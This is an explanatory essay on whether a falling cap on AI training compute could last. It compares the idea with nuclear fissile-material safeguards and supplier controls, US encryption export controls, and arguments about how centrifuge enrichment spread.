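# Nuclear and encryption controls as precedents for limits on AI compute

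## Know-how, physical inputs and a falling cap on AI compute

A compute cap is a proposed rule against training any artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a stated amount of computation. People debating whether such a rule could last tend to draw on two precedents. One is nuclear weapons, which few states have acquired, although anyone who can follow the open physics literature has long been able to work out the basic design. The other is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, then dropped most of the restrictions around 2000.

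Neither nuclear nor encryption controls stopped the spread of know-how, meaning knowledge of how to make something, such as a bomb design, a cipher or a method of training an AI system. People can copy know-how, and nobody can recall it. Failures of nuclear secrecy were irreversible, as Vermeer (2024) observes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the US research institute RAND, and a determined research programme could reach the same result without stealing anything. Yet the outcomes differed. President John F. Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired them, out of dozens that could, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. With encryption, Vermeer judges that the US rules very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong products, but that motivated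 users, probably the ones who most worried the security agencies, got them anyway.

Secrecy failed in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The usual explanation is that a bomb needs a rare material as well as a design, while a cipher needs only an ordinary computer. AI resembles encryption in that its methods and finished models are information, but it resembles nuclear weapons in that training a leading model takes a scarce physical input, thousands of specialised chips.

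### Materials, keys and computation

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain its chain reaction. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Reactors produce plutonium, which is then chemically separated from the spent fuel.

Uranium for weapons is made by enrichment. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which splits readily; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment plants, which today mostly use long cascades of centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. The same type of machine can do both, so inspectors always take an interest in civilian plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that checks whether anyone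 is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Supplier controls are a separate set of rules under which exporting states refuse or license the sale of sensitive goods.

An encryption key is the secret number that sets how a cipher scrambles a message. The cipher itself can be public. If it is well designed, an eavesdropper without the key can do little better than try every possible key. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A computer can try all of the roughly one trillion values of a 40-bit key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38, too many for any computer to try. In the 1990s, companies deliberately weakened some of their encryption, mainly by using short keys, so that US rules would let them sell it abroad. These weakened versions were called export-grade encryption.

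Training is how an AI model adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed rather than the total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Ten thousand A100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which a real training run might reach, would perform about 10^25 FLOP.

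Training produces a file of parameters, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training required.

Among an AI system's inputs and outputs, only the hardware is hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) centres its case on this point, arguing that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain. If AI has a counterpart to fissile material, the best candidate is compute, in the wider sense that includes both processing power and the chips that supply it.

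### Why the cap has to fall

A cap on compute is an indirect way to limit what AI systems can do. It works only as long as a given amount of training compute yields the same level of capability. That level, known as algorithmic efficiency, rises as researchers improve their methods and data.

If training in year t is e(t) times as efficient as it is today, a run of C FLOP that year is worth a run of e(t) × C FLOP today. To keep capability at the level that X FLOP achieves now, regulators have to set the cap at X / e(t). If efficiency doubled every year, a round number chosen only for illustration, the cap would have to halve every year, falling to a thirty-second of its first level after five years and about a thousandth after ten. Faster chips would make evasion easier still. If chip speed also doubled every two years, matching a forbidden run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about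 three chips in a decade. The true rates matter a great deal and researchers dispute them, but they agree that efficiency and chip speed are rising. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable systems each year, while regulators enforcing a falling cap have to detect smaller and smaller runs.

Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, but they also give reasons to raise one. Regulators may learn that the models above the threshold are fairly harmless. And as efficiency improves and computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more modest organisations, which burdens them and costs more to supervise. A falling cap makes this second problem worse, because smaller organisations come within its scope both as computation gets cheaper and as the cap is lowered.

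Heim and Koessler were also writing about a milder measure than a cap, a threshold that regulators would use as a first filter to decide which models to examine. They say that compute alone should generally not determine what a developer must do, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. A cap would use the same proxy to prohibit training outright, where errors do more harm. Heim and Koessler would also count only the main training run and leave out later refinements, even though they cite estimates that such refinements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. That imprecision is tolerable for a reporting duty, but under a ban a developer could stop just below the limit and then refine the model, so the cap would have to cover the later work or be set lower to allow for it.

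### What is in force at the end of 2026

No global cap on training compute is in force as of early December 2026. The European Union and the United States have set compute thresholds that triggered duties for developers without making larger training runs illegal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

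Recent international talks on AI have not focused on capping compute. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but not limits on computation. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue, but Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Days later he and the leaders of six US companies signed an AI safety accord, but nothing in it legally compels them to change their behaviour, according to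 Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

Some proposals come closer. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined US legislation that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

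In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI foresaw an inspectorate like the IAEA for projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Its position has since shifted. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's new proposal, also of 30 November, is to limit how capable systems may become, with thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An advantage of such a limit is that it would not need lowering each time algorithms improved. But measuring perplexity requires running the model, so an inspector would need access to it. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Between governments that distrust each other,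 being able to verify a limit this way probably matters more than not having to lower it.

### Denial and mutual limits

People debating limits on AI compute often conflate denial with mutual limits. In denial, one group of states withholds something from others without their agreement. Export controls are the standard case. In a mutual limit, parties accept a restriction on themselves and let others verify that they comply. Denial leaves the denying states free to keep building and gives everyone else a reason to find another source. A mutual limit is much harder to obtain, but in return for its restraint each party gets evidence that its rivals are holding back too.

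The United States first tried to control nuclear technology by denying it to other countries. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all fissionable material under a federal commission and barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. That same year it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Soviet Union refused the plan because it saw a scheme to cement American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop further spread. The treaty is a mutual but unequal limit. Most members promise not to build nuclear weapons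 and accept IAEA safeguards, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Exporting states also continued the policy of denial through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The encryption controls relied only on denial. Americans could lawfully use strong ciphers at home, while foreign customers got weak ones. The United States promised no restraint of its own in return, and no inspectors checked compliance. The collapse of these controls is therefore good evidence about attempts to withhold a product that can be copied, but much weaker evidence about verified mutual limits, which nobody tried. The nuclear controls combined denial with mutual limits, so it is hard to say how much each achieved.

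A global compute cap would be a mutual limit, because it has to bind the leading states too. Restrictions on chip sales to China are a form of denial, because they leave American companies free to train models of any size. Many proposals contain both. Amodei's plan of September 2026 combined global coordination on the pace of AI development with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, as The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes China's concern that such calls are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up. The Soviet Union made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. Mutual limits and denial can be compatible, since a group that has accepted a cap may need to deny chips to states that stay outside it. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" framework, which Hatz describes,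 works this way. The order matters, though, because a state that has just been denied chips will scrutinize any limit that the states denying them then propose.

Governments can also deny access to finished AI systems. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, says that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. It argues that such measures fall far short and that only an international prohibition would be enough.

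### What counts as outlasting

A control survives the spread of know-how if it still prevents the outcome, or greatly delays it, after the know-how is public. By this standard, the nuclear regime can still count as a success despite ten nuclear-armed states, because dozens had the means. A control can also fail while still having an effect. The encryption rules made strong products less common, but if their purpose was to keep those products from determined adversaries, reducing casual use did not achieve it.

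To meet this standard, a control must have helped make the outcome rare, since an outcome may also be rare because few people wanted it. What counts as "greatly delays" depends on the purpose of the delay. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on safety. A falling cap could provide that delay and still be inadequate for someone who wants superintelligence never to exist, since that goal requires a control that lasts indefinitely.

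### Five questions for each case

Vermeer compares technologies by asking, among other things, whether they have controllable physical assets and high barriers to entry. Sastry and colleagues ask whether an input is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and how concentrated its supply is. The five questions below draw on both lists and add one, whether the amount needed stays the same.

1. Is there a scarce physical input? Being physical is not enough. Vermeer remarks that governments can probably always find some physical asset to regulate, and encryption too runs on machines. The input has to be something that the maker cannot do without and cannot easily get elsewhere.

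2. Is the minimum amount of it fixed? Inspectors design their methods around a quantity that matters. If that quantity shrinks, a system of control can decay with no cheating at all. Sastry and colleagues do list algorithmic and hardware progress among the threats to compute governance.

3. Can it be seen or counted? For a falling cap, the relevant site is the smallest one that could break the rule, which may look nothing like the giant data centres of the leading companies. Seeing a site is also different from knowing what goes on inside, when the same equipment does permitted and forbidden work.

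4. Can the finished product be copied? Where every unit takes fresh material, a breach yields a limited number of units and the control goes on working against everybody else. Where copies cost nothing, one theft or one publication may end it.

5. Who bears the cost of control? A government may pay for inspectors out of its own budget, or it may load the cost onto companies, which have customers to lose and lawyers to hire. Vermeer's warning from the encryption years is against policies that set national security against economic strength. With a falling cap, the number of people who pay can also grow every year.

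## How controls on fissile material outlasted the spread of bomb design

People who count nuclear control as a success credit the control of fissile material rather than secrecy about bomb design, which broke down early and in public.

### Three breaches of secrecy

The US government itself made the first large disclosure. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth explained the physics of fission and the industrial methods the Manhattan Project had used to make plutonium and enriched uranium, but left out how the weapons were built. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, approved the release partly to define what its scientists could and could not discuss. A Russian translation appeared in Moscow in 1946. Groves thought the explosions had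 already disclosed the most important information. He testified that the big secret was "that the thing went off" (quoted in Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

Two decades later, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two main US centres for weapons design, tested how far an outsider could get in designing a bomb from open literature. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Intelligence analysts had once asked which country would be fourth to get the bomb, but after France tested one in 1960, they began to ask how many more would follow. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US documents, has collected the surviving records.

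In spring 1964, Livermore asked two physicists fresh from their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon with a militarily significant yield, as if for a small country with no access to secrets. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a permanent post at the laboratory. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could steer them through facial expressions.

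The US Department of Energy still withholds the team's bibliography. The team remarked that, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year, but it took about three, or roughly three person-years of work. The team considered their final design, a plutonium weapon, credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

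Whether the design would have worked is less clear than people who cite the experiment often suggest. A State Department official called it workable. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told the team their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as Hiroshima's. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is unconvinced. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer codes that the team did not have, and their results disagreed with the team's. The reviewers thought there was no good basis for confidence in the expected yield. The Department of Energy has blacked out most of their critique, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem was. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, against about 15 at Hiroshima, and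 he considers it unwarranted to cite the experiment as evidence that bombs are easy to design.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, as these three ranked in the top quarter of US physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey much less than the public imagined, because so much of the skill comes from practice and judgement. Bomb-making know-how is therefore somewhat harder to copy than a cipher. Even so, designing a bomb has rarely held back a state that had the fissile material. Eight states have openly tested nuclear weapons, and each got a nuclear explosion on its first attempt, although North Korea's in 2006 was very small. Some had help, which is further evidence that designs did not stay secret. Spies gave the Soviet Union the American plutonium design, and most analysts believe that China gave Pakistan one of its own designs.

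In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction, which American courts almost never do against a publisher. During the appeal, a researcher helping the defence found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so the article brought readers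 no closer to having one unless they already had fissile material.

### The cost of making the material

In the Livermore report, C. R. Henry also estimated what the imaginary country would spend to turn its design, which had taken three person-years, into five to ten weapons a year. He found that the plutonium would be the major expense. According to the National Security Archive, he calculated that 50 kilograms of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the uranium and plutonium. A typical estimate for these facilities was $60 million, more than half a billion dollars at today's prices. Running them would take 100 tons of uranium, several hundred staff and about $10 million a year.

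The Manhattan Project also spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing bombs. Of the roughly $1.9 billion it had spent by the end of 1945, more than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the enriched uranium and the plutonium. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs.

The case for material control rests on these proportions. A state that knows the design still needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which separates out the plutonium. Such plants are large, hard to hide, and take years to build and run. Satellites can detect a reactor's construction and its waste heat, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect at a distance. Other governments therefore get some warning and some time to act. The case is weaker for enrichment, because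 gas centrifuges fit into much smaller buildings, but plutonium production is harder to shrink.

Few states have such plants. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists significant enrichment or reprocessing facilities in only 15 states, even counting some facilities that are idle or of uncertain status. Nine of these are the nuclear-armed states, and the other six are Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. A state that wants to know who might be about to build a bomb therefore has few countries to watch, provided that the list is complete.

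Libya is a good example of how little use a bomb design is on its own. When it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it handed over weapon drawings and centrifuge parts bought from a smuggling network, but it had not produced any highly enriched uranium.

### Counting the material

States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons may still run reactors and even enrichment plants. According to IAEA training slides, safeguards there aim to detect diversion in a timely way and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

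A state first declares its nuclear material and submits the design of each facility that will hold any. Inspectors then compare the building with the drawings and check that nobody has misused it, according to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The operator and the IAEA divide the facility into material balance areas, zones with defined measuring points where material enters and leaves. The operator records every transfer, and the national authority reports it to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. States submitted almost a million accounting entries in 2014, according to the IAEA (2015).

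The operator measures all the nuclear material on site, usually once a year. Inspectors check the records against the reports and repeat some of the measurements. They count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory.

The agency also has to decide how large a loss matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment first. Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that these are planning figures for inspections and should not be read as the minimum needed for a bomb.

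To find out whether any material has gone, inspectors compare what should be in a balance area with what they can measure there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a small plant handles plutonium and reports the following for one year. The figures are invented. The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error on each line.

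| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 0.3 |
| Receipts | 400 | 1.2 |
| Shipments | 380 | 1.2 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 118 | 0.4 |

The plant should hold 100 + 400 − 380 = 120 kilograms. It holds 118, so MUF is 2 kilograms. That could be theft, but it could also be error, since every figure in the balance is a measurement. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

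√(0.3² + 1.2² + 1.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.8 kg

If the inspectors accept false alarms in 5 per cent of the balances where no material was taken, and the errors follow a normal distribution, they should set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.9 kilograms. The missing 2 kilograms would not trigger it. If someone had taken a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off more than 99 per cent of the time.

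The same method works much less well in a big plant. If every figure in the table were ten times larger, the percentage accuracy would be the same, but the combined error would be about 18 kilograms and the alarm level about 29. A theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. Real plants can be larger still. Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to Kristensen and Korda. Such fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant would handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, twice the flow in the enlarged example. At plants of this size, inspectors need to calculate balances more often and rely more on continuous monitoring.

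An annual balance would also reveal a loss too late if a state could turn the material into a weapon within weeks. The agency therefore sets a detection time, the longest it aims to take to notice a diversion, based on how long it would take to convert the material into weapon components. The usual goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

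These goals correspond to two ways of cheating. A state might take small amounts over a long period, which the IAEA glossary calls protracted diversion, or a whole significant quantity at once, which it calls abrupt diversion. The yearly balance is mainly a check on protracted diversion, and interim inspections are mainly a check on abrupt diversion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017) notes that the IAEA has in practice put more weight on the yearly check.

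Inspectors rely heavily on seals and cameras to track material between visits. Once they have measured a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras monitor places such as the ponds where operators store spent fuel. Inspectors call an unbroken record of where the material has been "continuity of knowledge". When someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, as Georgia Tech explains, inspectors lose that record, and with it confidence about what is happening at the site. Reinstalling the cameras later does not restore the record.

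The IAEA's safeguards operation is fairly small. Around 2020, the American Nuclear Society reported that 1,314 facilities and other locations were under safeguards, with 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras. Inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field, an average of about ten days per location. By its own count, the IAEA spent about €131 million of its regular budget on safeguards in 2014, plus €32 million in additional contributions.

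All of this depends on the significant quantity staying the same. The uranium figures date from at least 1980 and are still in use. Such figures are partly a matter of choice. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, at a cost its members would be reluctant to meet. Under a compute cap that halved every year, inspectors would face a change of that size annually.

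### Undeclared plants and supplier lists

Inspectors who audit nuclear material can check only what a state declares. Until 1991 IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities and found that the material there matched its records. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. Iraq's declarations had been largely correct for the material that inspectors checked, but far from complete.

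The agency responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a plan to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA's glossary, this led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect dust. Enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can often tell from them what was done in a building.

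If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that by 2024 the agency could draw this conclusion for 75 states, out of 137 with additional protocols and 190 under safeguards of some kind. The protocol is voluntary, and Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment plants, have long declined to sign one.

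Inspection catches a plant once it exists, while supplier controls are meant to stop a state from building one, or at least to slow it down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards, but does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. The Zangger Committee published its "trigger list" in 1974, so called because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.

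In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France, a major exporter, had not joined yet either. The main suppliers, including France, began meeting in London in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common guidelines in 1978. Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its nuclear weapons program as ordinary industrial goods, so in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use items such as machine tools and special alloys. Its members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

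The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. It has no treaty or inspectors of its own, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws. In 2008, at American urging, the group made an exception to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, even though India had kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Korea and Pakistan both tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s. South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 under heavy American pressure and has never built a bomb. France stopped work on Pakistan's order in 1978, also under pressure. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium with centrifuge technology stolen from the Netherlands, and could probably have assembled a weapon by the late 1980s. Supplier pressure helped to end South Korea's programme, although the country also depended on American troops for its defence. Such pressure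 also closed one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb and probably delayed its programme by some years.

### Forecasts, reversals and thefts

When Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers, there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At the end of the 1970s there were six to eight, depending on whether one counts India's single test and South Africa's first device. Kristensen and Korda count nine in January 2026: the original four, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Including South Africa, six states have acquired nuclear weapons since Kennedy spoke, or about one a decade. Over the same period, civilian nuclear power spread to about thirty countries, and computers far better than Livermore's became common in homes.

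Some states have given up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and Taiwan stopped programmes or preparations before they had a weapon. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist had defected, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor to cut off a potential source of plutonium.

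When Kennedy warned that there could be 25 nuclear states, he in effect assumed that many of the states able to build weapons would decide to. The gap between 25 and nine is therefore the combined effect of the controls and everything else that led governments to do without the bomb. It does show that the spread of bomb design was not enough by itself to spread the weapons.

A state or terrorist group that stole fissile material would not need a plant to produce it. Safeguards do little to prevent theft, because most of the world's weapon-usable material is outside them. Kristensen and Korda put the global stock at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. International inspectors or treaty partners monitor less than 1 per cent of the uranium and a little over a quarter of the plutonium. The security of the rest depends on its owners' guards and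 bookkeeping, and outsiders know only roughly how much there is. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of Russia's weapons uranium has a margin of error of 120 tonnes either way, or more than 4,000 significant quantities.

The recorded thefts are still mostly small. The IAEA's trafficking database holds 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Most of these did not involve anything that could go into a bomb. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reported that only 14 per cent of all the incidents involved nuclear material. The missing items were mainly radioactive sources from industry and medicine. Seizures of potentially weapon-usable material mostly amounted to grams. The last seizure of kilograms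 was in 1994, when Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity, in a car in Prague.

This record is encouraging, but it includes only cases that governments discovered and chose to report, so nobody knows how many sales succeeded. It also starts in 1993, which leaves out the largest suspected theft. Kristensen and Korda note that Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965. That would be about 11 significant quantities, a large amount for a state without a bomb.

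Yet even a theft on that scale would have been a one-time gain, and Israel's arsenal today does not depend on it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel has about 870 kilograms of plutonium for weapons, produced in a reactor at Dimona that is believed to be still running more than sixty years after it started.

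## The argument that restraint, not supply control, limited nuclear weapons

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Crediting material control with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small requires assuming that fissile material is hard to make, which Kemp thinks stopped being true decades ago. If he is right, many governments could have made their own weapon-grade uranium but decided against it, and supplier controls deserve less credit than they usually get.

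### How enrichment became cheap

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. Instead, it built a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the isotopes by pushing the gas through porous barriers. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp writes that this plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he continues, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in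 2014.

The improvement was a matter of know-how, much of which Gernot Zippe brought to the West from the Soviet Union. Zippe, an Austrian, had helped develop a simple, reliable centrifuge there as a prisoner of war. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. A team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, a US government contractor, then built and ran a set of linked centrifuges in only 15 months, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

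Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he concluded that technology had once been a barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary industry had become able to make the machines, even though they had not become much simpler. Citing Kemp's article, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help. The count in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) is 14.

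A bomb needs as much fissile material today as it did in 1970. If Kemp is right, the controls weakened anyway because that material became easier to make. Regulators enforcing a falling compute cap would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of compute while compute also became cheaper to produce.

Some of Kemp's evidence comes from studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. The American ones only partly support him. In 1960 Union Carbide concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant. It estimated that this would take highly industrialised countries such as West Germany or Sweden about five years, and non-industrial ones such as Cuba or Egypt about eight. But it expected the non-industrial countries to need an industrial partner and to have trouble keeping the plant secret. When Union Carbide revised the study in 1964,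 it lengthened most of these estimates and concluded that non-industrial countries could not develop centrifuges on their own.

Kemp's claim about nearly all states therefore depends on how far their industries have advanced since then. They have advanced a great deal, but the countries in his sample may not be typical. A government that starts a centrifuge programme presumably expects to finish it, so the success of those that tried may overstate what an average country could do.

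Centrifuge plants are also hard to find. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that a plant can look like any other industrial building, draws little power and leaks almost no gas. They consider it impractical to detect a secret plant unless someone already knows where it is. Even if a plant is declared, its owner can switch from reactor fuel to weapon-grade uranium before other governments have time to react.

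### Why most capable states stopped

Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that this is the usual pattern, and that most such countries seem content to know they could build a weapon if they needed one. He gives two main reasons. Many of these countries have close economic and security ties with the United States that building a bomb would put at risk. Most governments have also promised by treaty not to build one, and many regard keeping that promise as part of being a responsible country. But Kemp says in his article that the causes of restraint are outside its scope, so his study is good evidence that many states could have made the material for a bomb but much weaker evidence about why they didn't build one.

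Jenkins thinks members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty value it because it spares them an arms race with their neighbours. He adds that fear may play a part, since a country that seeks nuclear weapons may be harmed before it gets them. In 2014 he counted only nine states that were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. All except Iraq and Syria had chosen to stop or been persuaded to.

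Some governments may have gone without nuclear weapons simply because they did not want them very much. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently for lack of a strong motive. He also cites Jacques Hymans, who pointed out in 2006 that the gap between the number of states able to build nuclear weapons and the number that have them keeps growing. Controls that work only by keeping states unable to build weapons cannot explain why this gap is growing.

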